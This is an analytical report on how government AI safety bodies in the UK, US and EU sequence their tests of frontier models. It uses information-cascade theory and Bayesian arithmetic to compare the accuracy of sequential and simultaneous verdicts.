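# Sequential and simultaneous verdicts by AI safety oversight bodies

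## Who tests frontier models, and in what order

AI oversight bodies are safety institutes, regulators and other public authorities that assess AI models for the dangers they may pose. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop. Several governments have founded such bodies since 2023, and more than one may examine the same model. They can do so one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones concluded, or at the same time, without knowing each other's conclusions.

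The difference matters because agreement between bodies is stronger evidence when they reach their verdicts independently. If two institutes test a model separately and both find it dangerous, a government has two pieces of evidence, but it has only one if the second institute merely followed the first. Economists have studied this problem, which they call an information cascade, since the early 1990s. They found that it can happen even when nobody is lazy or timid, because a careful person who reasons correctly may do best to follow earlier decisions. Whether AI oversight runs this risk depends first on who the bodies are, what they are allowed to do, what they publish and when each gets access to a model.

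### The bodies and their powers

The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they can act autonomously, and how well the developers' safeguards hold. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill, and that only legislation would change this. In practice, the large developers have given it access before release under voluntary agreements.

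The order of testing matters partly because testing takes time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year, distinguishes three levels of testing. Quick automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard rounds with manual work take one to two weeks. The deepest assessments, in which specialists spend long sessions trying to get dangerous help from the model, can take several weeks. A body that receives a model two weeks before its release therefore cannot run every test it knows how to run.

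The institute's American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name it had during most of the events of 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency to which the centre belongs, now titles its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name was in official use by 16 October 2026, when the centre and two security agencies issued joint advice on AI incidents, which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes. The new name still refers to artificial intelligence, for which "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official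 communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports a cable that extended the term to the State Department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles. This report uses "the US centre" for all three names.

Like the British institute, the US centre relies on developers' consent. It makes voluntary agreements with them and runs unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also represents American interests abroad against what NIST calls burdensome and unnecessary regulation by foreign governments, which a neutral tester would not do. In May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow evaluation before release, and confirmed updated versions of its 2024 agreements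 with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June an executive order called for a further voluntary process through which companies could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before wider release. The order also included a provision against turning that process into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on 8 November. The British government has since October promised its institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By November the US centre had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the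 centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Up to the spring of 2026, the US centre published assessments under its own name, including one in April of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, in which National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. The White House and the centre did not immediately respond to Gizmodo. A White House spokeswoman gave the Journal a statement about many agencies contributing to the president's agenda, which neither confirmed nor denied the directive.

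Later events support the report in part. On 17 July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which concerns an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the model a month before, so the assessment revealed nothing about an unreleased American product. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as no longer publishing its research. The centre still issues guidance, and on 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft document to public comment. But guidance on how to test, unlike a test result, could not influence another body's conclusion about a particular model.

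The EU AI Office has firmer powers because it enforces a law. It is part of the European Commission, which has sole authority over general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Office may demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for technical access, including to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may request that the developer reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date the Commission could begin enforcing these rules.

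The Office's main publication on frontier models, a July 2025 code of practice, contains rules for developers but no test results. A developer that signs the code sends the Office a report on a model's risks at about the time it puts the model on the European market, and includes any available reports by independent outside evaluators. The Office therefore tends to consider a model late, when others have already reached conclusions about it. It has the strongest powers of the three bodies, and its code makes it the least isolated from others' findings. Other countries, including France and Japan, have institutes modelled on Britain's; Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten.

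### From findings to verdicts

The British and American testers have avoided passing or failing models. In *Early lessons*, staff of the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for evaluations to certify with confidence that a system is safe. The American assessment of GLM-5.2 is typical in giving no overall verdict, which leaves ministers to decide whether the model is a concern. NIST judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Its overall abilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities resembled those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Its safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American reference models, yet it seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

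The theory of information cascades needs a simple verdict from each body, meaning its conclusion on a model, which in the simplest case is either "clear" or "restrict". To get from findings to a verdict, a body needs a threshold, which is the probability of danger at which it restricts a model. Two bodies with identical findings can reach opposite verdicts if one tolerates more risk. The UK institute has been working towards something similar. It wants to identify specific capabilities that signal severe risk and define in advance which test results would count as reaching them. Once a body has done that and attached a consequence to those results, its verdict follows almost mechanically from its findings.

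Verdicts to restrict a model do exist, but the best-known ones came from elsewhere in government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing one source familiar with the matter, reported that two White House offices asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners with government approval. The offices were the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios called it the first time the US government had pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch. The process meant to handle such cases did not exist yet, as OpenAI's executives complained in a briefing that month. By August the administration was finalising a pre-release security review, which according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) would cover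 only closed models, those whose developers keep tight control of them.

"Clear" is harder to observe, since usually the company just releases the model and no authority objects. Reducing the findings to two verdicts is a considerable simplification, because published findings show far more than an outcome. The simplification is most accurate where a government keeps its findings private and other governments learn only whether the release went ahead, which has been roughly the American position on unreleased models since the summer of 2026.

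### The order of testing, 2024 to 2026

Britain and the United States began by testing frontier models together. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding to develop a common approach, and by the end of the year their AI safety institutes had published two joint reports, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. For each report, both institutes ran their own tests on the model before its release.

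Raconteur, covering both evaluations from the British side, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed other models in biological research and engineering, but that testers found several ways around its guardrails. The o1 model performed about as well overall as GPT-4o, the older OpenAI model used for comparison. Both companies objected that the British and American methods did not match. The mismatch is a nuisance for a developer who has to satisfy two examiners, but it makes the evidence stronger in one respect, because two teams with different tests are less likely to make the same mistake.

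After that, the UK institute typically received models before the public did. This changed on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without having given it to the institute. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations had the model, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had described it in the same way. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

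Three weeks later, on 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The report suggested that the earlier refusal was part of a policy. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes the sources for the claim. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior administration official said that Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, that the developers were American companies, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Nobody confirmed it on the record. Anthropic gave Politico no comment, OpenAI gave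 Bloomberg none, and the White House did not answer either outlet's questions.

The official's remark and de Zoete's letter can be reconciled, although a policy covering every new frontier model would have covered GPT-6 Astra too. American testers may have finished with Astra early enough for the British to test it before the release, or Washington may have applied the policy less firmly than it announced it. The public statements do not settle which.

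The evidence for the reversal is likewise firm in some parts and soft in others. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. Reuters, in a story The Straits Times ran as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), received no immediate response from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke on the record, but only about current testing, saying that scientists at the institute were now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. In a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, Narayan spoke of working with the US government to "retain" access, which leaves open whether Britain had lost it. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country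 dependent on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the figure probably comes from the dates of those reports. The actual interruption may have been longer, and for Mythos 5.1 it had begun by 1 September.

Since the reversal, the UK institute has tested and published again. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6 Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyberattack test yet, a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the institute cautioned that the network had no human defenders and that the testers worked without the safeguards that normally stop a model from assisting in attacks.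 The testers also believed the models' real abilities exceeded what they had reported, and asked readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections. The institute published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the model's release, so an American body that wanted to know the British view before the launch would have had to ask for it.

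The Office of the National Cyber Director appears in all three American episodes of 2026: the request about GPT-5.6, the request about the UK institute and, through its head, the reported order to stop publishing. If the reports are right, a White House cybersecurity office has decided the sequence in which testers see a model and how much others learn about the results. Its stated reason was to protect American systems, and nothing suggests that anyone considered how the sequence would affect the quality of the combined judgement.

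### What makes verdicts sequential or simultaneous

Private evidence is information that a body has learned from its own tests and sources and that others cannot see. It stops being private once the body publishes it. Every other government can see Britain's December results, but any findings the US centre made about the same models remain private unless Washington shares them.

Verdicts are sequential when the bodies give them in turn and each body knows the earlier ones. They are simultaneous when each body gives its verdict without knowing the others, even if the verdicts come at different times. If American testers finish in June and British testers start in July without hearing the American conclusion, the two verdicts are simultaneous. Two teams working in the same week can still influence each other through a phone call. A US-first rule fixes the order of access, but it produces sequential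 verdicts only to the extent that the British learn what the Americans concluded. The British may already infer something from receiving the model.

Blind parallel assessment is a stricter arrangement, in which each body tests the model and records its conclusion before learning any other body's. Pooling then means combining the bodies' evidence or conclusions afterwards. The joint tests of 2024 were parallel, and the single joint report was a form of pooling. Running separate tests did not by itself make them blind, because each institute would also have had to record its conclusion before the two compared notes. The cooperation gave them no particular reason to do so, since its purpose was to share methods and findings.

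The last term, public belief, is the probability an outsider would assign to a model being dangerous, based only on the verdicts already announced. A body that tests a model after others have announced their verdicts has to combine this public belief with its own private evidence.

### Weighing a test result: Bayes' rule

The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a statement is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

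odds after the result = odds before the result × (probability of the result if the model is dangerous ÷ probability of the result if the model is safe)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a dangerous model would produce this result as a safe one. A ratio of 1 means the test is uninformative, since both kinds of model produce the result equally often.

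Suppose a body believes, before any testing, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Its tests have an accuracy of 70%, where accuracy, written p, is the probability that one body's private evidence points to the truth. For simplicity, this accuracy is the same for dangerous and safe models. The tests then point to danger for 70% of dangerous models and, mistakenly, for 30% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio for a result that points to danger is p ÷ (1 − p), which here is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3. Such a result moves the odds of danger from 1:9 to 7:27, which is a probability of 7/34, or about 21%.

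Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that a test is right 70% of the time. The test flags 70 of the dangerous models and 270 of the 900 safe ones, so only 70 of the 340 flagged models, or about 21%, are dangerous. This share is lower than many people expect because dangerous models are rare enough in this example that false alarms outnumber true ones by almost four to one.

A reassuring result lowers the probability of danger. The likelihood ratio is 3/7, so the odds of danger fall from 1:9 to 1:21, a probability of about 4.5%. A body with a 20% threshold would restrict the model after the alarming result and clear it after the reassuring one. Anyone who knows the body's prior, accuracy and threshold can therefore infer its test result from its verdict, even if it publishes nothing else.

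The same arithmetic applies when bodies pool their results. If two bodies with 70% accuracy both find evidence of danger, the ratio of 7/3 applies twice. The odds become 49 to 81 and the probability about 38%, well above what either body could justify alone. If their results conflict, the two ratios cancel and the probability returns to 10%. This holds only if the two bodies' errors are independent, given whether the model is actually dangerous. Two institutes that run the same test suite on the same version of a model will tend to make the same errors, so multiplying their ratios overstates the strength of their combined evidence.

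All of this assumes that each ratio reflects a test. A body that arrives late knows its own result directly, but has to infer from the other bodies' verdicts what they saw. Under Bayes' rule it should use both, and it can do so responsibly. But the other verdicts together may carry so much weight that the body would reach the same conclusion whichever way its own result pointed. The next body then can't learn anything about those tests from the verdict. When is it rational for a later oversight body to set its own evidence aside and follow the verdicts before it? And does blind parallel assessment, with pooling only after every body has recorded its conclusion, prevent this?

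## How ignoring one's own evidence can be rational

A later oversight body is right to follow earlier verdicts when they are stronger evidence than any result its own tests could give. Among equally good bodies, this can happen as early as the third verdict. Two economics papers reached this conclusion independently. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, studied people who choose in turn among many options, only one of which is right. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked mainly with a choice between two options, which is closer to an oversight body's choice between "clear" and "restrict".

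Neither paper deals with regulators. The nearest case is a journal referee who reads a submitted manuscript and forms an opinion that may be mistaken. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that if she learns another journal has already rejected the manuscript, she should lean towards rejecting it too, and that a third referee who learns of two rejections should lean further. A good manuscript may therefore never be published.

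### The set-up

Suppose five bodies, A, B, C, D and E, judge an AI model in that order. Before any testing, the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each body runs its own tests, all with the same accuracy p, which is greater than one half. The bodies' errors are independent, given whether the model is dangerous. Each body then announces "restrict" or "clear", and later bodies see the verdict but not the test results. Every body wants its own verdict to be right and considers the two possible mistakes equally bad, so it restricts the model when the probability of danger is above 50%.

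An even chance of danger is a much higher starting probability than the 10% in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. It makes the problem symmetric, so every calculation about "restrict" also holds for "clear", and it simplifies the arithmetic. The odds start at 1 to 1, and at p = 0.7 each alarming result again multiplies them by 7/3 and each reassuring one by 3/7, so the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of alarming and reassuring results.

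### Body by body

A decides first, so it has no earlier verdicts to consider. If its tests are alarming, the odds of danger become 7 to 3, a probability of 70%, and A restricts the AI model. If they are reassuring, A clears it. Either way, everyone can infer A's test result from its verdict.

Suppose A has restricted. If B's tests are also alarming, the odds rise to 49 to 9, a probability of 84.5%, and B restricts too. If B's tests are reassuring, they cancel A's exactly, the odds return to 1 to 1, and B is indifferent. Banerjee assumes that an indifferent body follows its own evidence, while Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that it tosses a coin. Under Banerjee's rule, B's verdict always matches B's tests, so everyone can infer B's results as well as A's.

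C now sees two verdicts to restrict and knows that two alarming test results led to them. Before C tests anything, public belief is 84.5%, or odds of 49 to 9. An alarming result would raise this to 92.7%. A reassuring result would multiply the odds by 3/7, giving 7 to 3, or 70%. That is still well above the threshold, so C restricts the AI model whatever its tests show.

C gives a reassuring result full weight, lowering its estimate from 84.5% to 70%, but one result cannot bring the estimate below 50%. Following its own tests instead would make C less accurate, because in this position a verdict to restrict is right 70% of the time and a verdict to clear only 30%.

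D sees three verdicts to restrict but can work out that C would have restricted whatever its own evidence showed. D therefore learns nothing from C's verdict, public belief stays at 84.5%, and D is in the same position C was in, as is every body after D. The cascade lasts until something from outside the sequence disturbs it.

If A and B disagree, their results cancel, so C decides as if it were first and D as if it were second. The verdicts can therefore be taken in pairs, and the first pair to agree starts a cascade. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of three decades of this research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) give an equivalent rule, that the next body disregards its own evidence once one verdict leads the other by two. With p = 0.7, A and B agree 58% of the time, and the chance that no cascade has begun after four verdicts is about 18%.

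In Banerjee's version, some people have no evidence at all. Each person receives a tip about which option is right with probability α, and a tip is correct with probability β. A wrong tip points to a random option, and there are so many options that two wrong tips almost never match. The first person follows her tip if she has one. The second follows his own tip if he has one and otherwise copies her.

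Suppose the first two people have chosen the same option and the third has a tip pointing elsewhere. The second may have had no tip and copied the first, with either the first person's tip right and the third's wrong, or the reverse. These two combinations are equally likely, each with probability α²β(1 − α)(1 − β). But the first two may also both have received the correct tip, which adds α³β²(1 − β) to the probability that their choice is right. The third person should therefore follow them, even though the second may have known nothing. An oversight body that had no time to test and copied its predecessor's verdict would influence later bodies in the same way.

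Banerjee also calculates the probability that nobody ever finds the right option, however many people choose, as (1 − α)(1 − β) ÷ (1 − α(1 − β)). If half the people receive tips (α = 0.5) and 70% of tips are correct (β = 0.7), the probability is 17.6%. If the same people chose without watching one another, somebody in a large group would almost certainly find it.

### Cascades and herds

In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues define a cascade as a case where "an individual's action does not depend on his private information signal". An oversight body is in a cascade when its best verdict is the same whatever the results of its own tests. A herd is a run of identical verdicts, whatever its cause.

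Five bodies that test in isolation may all find an AI model dangerous and restrict it. Their verdicts form a herd but not a cascade, since each body would have cleared the model if its own tests had come out differently. Pressure can also produce a herd, as it would if allied governments matched each other's verdicts to avoid a quarrel. Bikhchandani and colleagues list sanctions on deviants, benefits from acting alike and a taste for conformity among the older explanations of uniform behaviour.

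A body is in a cascade when it would give the same verdict whatever its own tests showed. C is in one as soon as A and B agree, before it has announced anything, and even if its own tests support their verdict. At p = 0.7, C's tests support that verdict 64% of the time. C overrules its own evidence only in the remaining 36%, but its verdict is the same in both cases.

### What the sequence costs

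A single body with p = 0.7 is right 70% of the time. If five bodies give simultaneous verdicts and a government then goes with the majority, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

16.8% (all five right) + 36.0% (four right) + 30.9% (three right) = 83.7%

A simple count is the best way to use these five results, because Bayes' rule gives the same verdict when the two possibilities start out equally likely and all tests are equally good.

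For sequential verdicts, suppose first that a torn body follows its own evidence. A and B are both right with probability 0.49, and everyone then follows them correctly. They are both wrong with probability 0.09, and everyone follows them into the error. They disagree with probability 0.42, and C and D then form a new pair. If C and D disagree as well, E's tests decide. The majority of the five is right with probability

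0.49 + 0.42 × (0.49 + 0.42 × 0.7) = 0.819

or 81.9%. The sequence costs less than two percentage points.

The same method gives the results for other numbers of bodies. All figures are percentages of cases in which the majority is right, with p = 0.7.

| Number of bodies | Simultaneous verdicts | Sequential verdicts, torn body follows its own tests | Sequential verdicts, torn body tosses a coin |
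|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| 5 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 75.1 |
| 7 | 87.4 | 83.4 | 75.3 |
| 9 | 90.1 | 84.0 | 75.3 |
| Very many | close to 100 | 84.5 | 75.3 |

When there are few bodies and all are equally accurate, sequential verdicts can lose little accuracy. With three bodies they lose none, as long as a body follows its own test when the evidence is evenly balanced. With five, sequential and simultaneous verdicts produce different majorities only if A and B agree and the tests of C, D and E all point the other way. If each test is right with probability p = 0.7, this happens in 4.4% of cases. In 3.1%, A and B are wrong, and the tests that C, D and E set aside would have produced the right majority. In the other 1.3%, A and B are right, and the cascade keeps three mistaken tests from producing the wrong majority. The difference is the net loss, p²(1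 − p)²(2p − 1), which never exceeds 1.8 percentage points for any p.

The gap widens as the number of bodies grows. Even a long sequence is never more than 84.5% accurate, because its outcome ultimately depends on one pair of bodies that agreed, and a pair that agrees is right with probability 0.49 ÷ 0.58. Seven simultaneous verdicts reach 87.4%. About ten governments have set up institutes of this kind, so the rows for seven and nine bodies describe plausible cases.

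Torn bodies that toss a coin do much more damage. If A restricts and B restricts too, B may have had a reassuring result and simply lost the toss. Two matching verdicts are then worth only 75.3% instead of 84.5%. C nevertheless follows them against its own tests, because a reassuring result lowers the probability of danger only to 57%. The cascade starts just as readily, on thinner evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues derived the probability that a long sequence of this kind ends in the correct cascade:

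p(p + 1) ÷ (2(1 − p + p²))

At p = 0.7 this is 1.19 ÷ 1.58, or 75.3%, and the majority verdict of five bodies deciding in sequence is right 75.1% of the time. So a body at the end of a very long queue is right only about five percentage points more often than it would be alone. The 2021 survey compares this gain with the gain if all bodies could see one another's evidence, in which case late bodies would almost always be right. Under the coin rule, the late body gets less than half of the possible gain at any accuracy, and about 18% of it at p = 0.7.

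Which rule suits oversight bodies better is partly a matter of judgement. Exact ties exist only because the bodies are exactly equal. In an appendix to the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if accuracy rises very slightly from each decider to the next, ties disappear, and deciders who would have been tied prefer their own evidence. An institute that has spent weeks on a round of tests also seems unlikely to let a coin toss decide whether it follows the result. The survey includes a case in which stubbornness helps. If B alone slightly overrates its own tests and always follows them when they conflict with A's, while later bodies still toss coins, the long-run figure at p = 0.7 rises from 75.3% to 80.6%.

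Even so, an individual body has no reason to behave differently. At p = 0.7, C's verdict is right 78.4% of the time if it watches A and B, and 70% if it does not. By following them, C improves its own verdict but keeps D and E from learning its test result. Banerjee calls this a herd externality, the harm that a person who joins a herd does to those behind her. Because of it, careful and honest bodies can reach a worse joint result than they would if kept apart. Keeping them apart helps only if somebody pools their verdicts, since a body that judges alone and never hears from the others is still right only 70% of the time.

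Both 1992 papers suggest keeping early deciders apart. Banerjee shows that a large enough population can do better if the first few people choose without seeing one another's choices and everyone after them sees all earlier choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues make a similar point about disclosing the first decisions only later, and suggest that a patient who wants a second opinion may do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said. Banerjee's result is for large groups, though. The table shows that separating three equal bodies does not improve accuracy if each follows its own test when the evidence is evenly balanced.

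### Agreement worth less than it looks

Sequential verdicts can also mislead the people who interpret them. Suppose all five bodies restrict an AI model. A minister who takes the verdicts for independent findings would raise 7/3 to the fifth power, get odds of about 69 to 1, and be 98.6% certain that the model is dangerous. But if each body knew the earlier verdicts, all five verdicts reflect only the results of A and B. The odds are then 49 to 9, which gives a probability of 84.5%, so the minister's chance of being wrong is about 1 in 6 rather than 1 in 70.

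Five simultaneous verdicts all agree in 17% of cases and are all wrong in 0.24%. When the bodies run the same tests but decide in sequence, all five verdicts agree in 58% of cases and are all wrong in 9%. A government that only counts verdicts would then see unanimity more than three times as often, but would have much less reason to trust it.

Even with only three bodies, unanimous verdicts are substantially weaker evidence when given in sequence than when given independently, although the majority is right equally often under either procedure. Three independent findings of danger make it 92.7% likely that the product is dangerous. In sequence, once A and B have agreed that it is dangerous, C's agreement leaves the probability at 84.5%. A ministry that takes products off the market only at 90% certainty would therefore wrongly withdraw the product if it read three sequential verdicts as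 independent. A ministry that knew the order and what each body had seen would not overrate the agreement, but it still couldn't recover the test result that C had set aside.

### Why the order of arrival decides the outcome

Suppose two of five bodies' test results are alarming and three are reassuring. If the bodies give their verdicts simultaneously, they always clear the AI model by three to two. If they give them in sequence, the outcome depends on which of the ten possible orders the results arrive in, even if torn bodies follow their own tests. In one order, the first two bodies, A and B, both hold alarming results, and all five bodies restrict the model. In three orders, A and B both hold reassuring results, and all five clear it. In the other six, A and B disagree, and the bodies clear it by four to one or three to two.

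Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on the order in which people choose. Banerjee illustrates this with 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, an example he credits to an anonymous referee. Everyone knows in advance that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people then receive private evidence for restaurant B. The one person with evidence for A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's evidence cancels hers, so he relies on A's small initial advantage and also goes there. He would have done so whatever his evidence was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision. All 100 end up at A, which is almost certainly worse. If the second person had followed his own evidence, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after her.

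The example is extreme, because the one person with evidence for restaurant A would arrive first only one time in a hundred. But it shows that a slight initial leaning removes the tie that might let the second body follow its own evidence, so a single verdict can start a cascade. This applies to oversight bodies, because nobody expects dangerous and safe AI models to be exactly equally common.

If each body's test is right with probability p = 0.7, the first two tests settle the outcome in 58% of cases, however many bodies follow. Whoever sets the order therefore decides whose mistakes will matter most. In 2026 the White House asked two developers to let American testers go first. If the British testers had then learned what the Americans concluded, the White House would have gained some of this influence, whether or not it intended to.

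### Why a small public fact can overturn a cascade

A cascade is more fragile than it looks. Suppose that A, B and C have restricted an AI model, and then a new public fact suggests that the model is safe, with the same 70% accuracy as a single body's tests. The public odds that the model is dangerous fall from 49:9 to 7:3. If D's tests are alarming, D restricts the model. If they are reassuring, the odds become even, and D follows its tests and clears the model. D's verdict depends on its own evidence again, so the cascade is over and later bodies can learn from that verdict.

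A public fact would have the same effect after the fiftieth verdict to restrict as after the second, because public belief is 84.5% at both points. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that public information has to offset only what the last informative choice conveyed, "even if millions subsequently imitated". If bodies that are torn between verdicts toss coins, the evidence behind a cascade is even weaker, and a public fact with an accuracy of only 57% can break it. Conformity that comes from sanctions or from the benefits of acting alike instead grows firmer as more people join in.

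When a cascade breaks, the next one may also be wrong, but repeated releases of public information help in the long run. In a numerical example with 1,000 sequential deciders and p = 0.75, Bikhchandani and colleagues found that a correct cascade was in progress at the end 81% of the time without any public information. This rose to 86% with an average of one release, as accurate as a single decider's evidence, and to 98% with ten.

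Public information always helps once a cascade has begun, because the verdicts have stopped conveying information that it could displace. Before the first verdict, however, it can do harm. The survey describes a public disclosure slightly more accurate than each private result. At p = 0.7, a report that is right 71% of the time and available from the start would outweigh A's tests, and then everyone else's. Every verdict would repeat the report and be right 71% of the time, whereas the majority of five sequential verdicts without the report would be right 81.9% of the time. A very accurate report would help at any point.

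Even the suspicion that something has changed can be enough to break a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues imagine that after 100 choices there is a 10% chance that the better option is redrawn at random, so the right answer changes in 5% of cases. If each person's private evidence is right 90% of the time and ties are settled by a coin toss, behaviour reverses in more than 9% of cases, because the doubt makes people consult their own evidence again and some of it is misleading. If the evidence is right only 70% of the time, the chance of a redraw would have to exceed about 21% to disturb a cascade. An update to an AI model after its first assessments would create this kind of doubt. Whether it led later bodies to rely on their own tests again would depend on how large they thought the change might be.

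### The premises

The results hold under the following conditions, which real oversight bodies meet to very different degrees.

- The AI model is either dangerous or safe, with nothing in between, and it does not change while the bodies judge it.
- Danger and safety are equally likely at the outset, and all the bodies agree on this.
- Each body can announce only "restrict" or "clear".
- All bodies have equally accurate private evidence and know this about each other. If A's were even slightly better, B would follow it at once.
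- The bodies' errors are independent, given the truth.
- All bodies have the same threshold, because they consider wrongly clearing an AI model exactly as bad as wrongly restricting it.
- Every body sees all earlier verdicts but none of the reasons for them. If the test results were visible, evidence would go on accumulating and a long sequence would almost certainly settle on the truth.
- The order is fixed and known, nobody can wait for others to go first, and testing costs nothing.
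- Every body applies Bayes' rule correctly and knows that the others do too, which is an assumption that economists have since tested on people in laboratories.
- Each body cares only about whether its own verdict is right. It gains nothing from agreeing with an ally, and it does not consider what later bodies could have learned from its evidence.

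## Unequal evaluators and unequal costs of error

Real oversight bodies are unlikely to be equally accurate, or to consider wrongly clearing an AI model exactly as bad as wrongly restricting it. These differences can make cascades start sooner. If one body is slightly more accurate than the others, its verdict can determine the verdicts of every body after it. If the bodies consider one error worse than the other, a single verdict can start a cascade in one direction, while a cascade in the other direction still takes two.

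### A slightly better first body

Suppose the chance of danger is still even and the threshold still 50%, but A is right 71% of the time and B, C, D and E 70%. If A restricts the model, the odds of danger are 71 to 29. A reassuring result from B's tests multiplies them by 3/7, giving 213 to 203, a probability of 51.2%. B therefore restricts the model whatever its tests show. C, D and E are then in the same position as B, so all five verdicts repeat A's and are right 71% of the time. If the same bodies gave simultaneous verdicts, the majority would be right 84.0% of the time. The five equal bodies judging in sequence reached 81.9%.

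Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) conclude that the third and later deciders are better off when the first is slightly less accurate than the others, rather than slightly more accurate. If A is right only 69% of the time and flags the model as unsafe, a reassuring result from B's tests lowers the odds that the model is unsafe from 69:31 to 207:217, just below even. B then clears the model, and later bodies can infer what B found. The majority of the five sequential verdicts is right 79.9% of the time, almost nine points higher than when A is right 71% of the time.

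The effect is this extreme because each body's tests have only two possible results. Bikhchandani and colleagues concede that it is often unrealistic for the first decider to settle everything, and that with more varied evidence the first decider would only have disproportionate influence.

They also argue that the best-informed decider will probably go first. Everyone would like to wait and learn from the others, but waiting has drawbacks, and whoever has the best evidence loses the least by deciding early. They doubt the opposite order would arise unless somebody imposed it.

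Having the more accurate bodies give their verdicts later helps because a body with better evidence is harder to sway. If the first body is right 71% of the time, any later body with higher accuracy follows its own tests. Once two bodies with 70% accuracy have agreed, a later one needs more than 84.5% accuracy to do the same. A body too inaccurate to break a cascade still does less harm at the end of the sequence, where nobody is left to copy it. If the body with 71% accuracy moves from first place to last, the majority of the five bodies is right 82.1% of the time instead of 71%.

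### Hearing the juniors first

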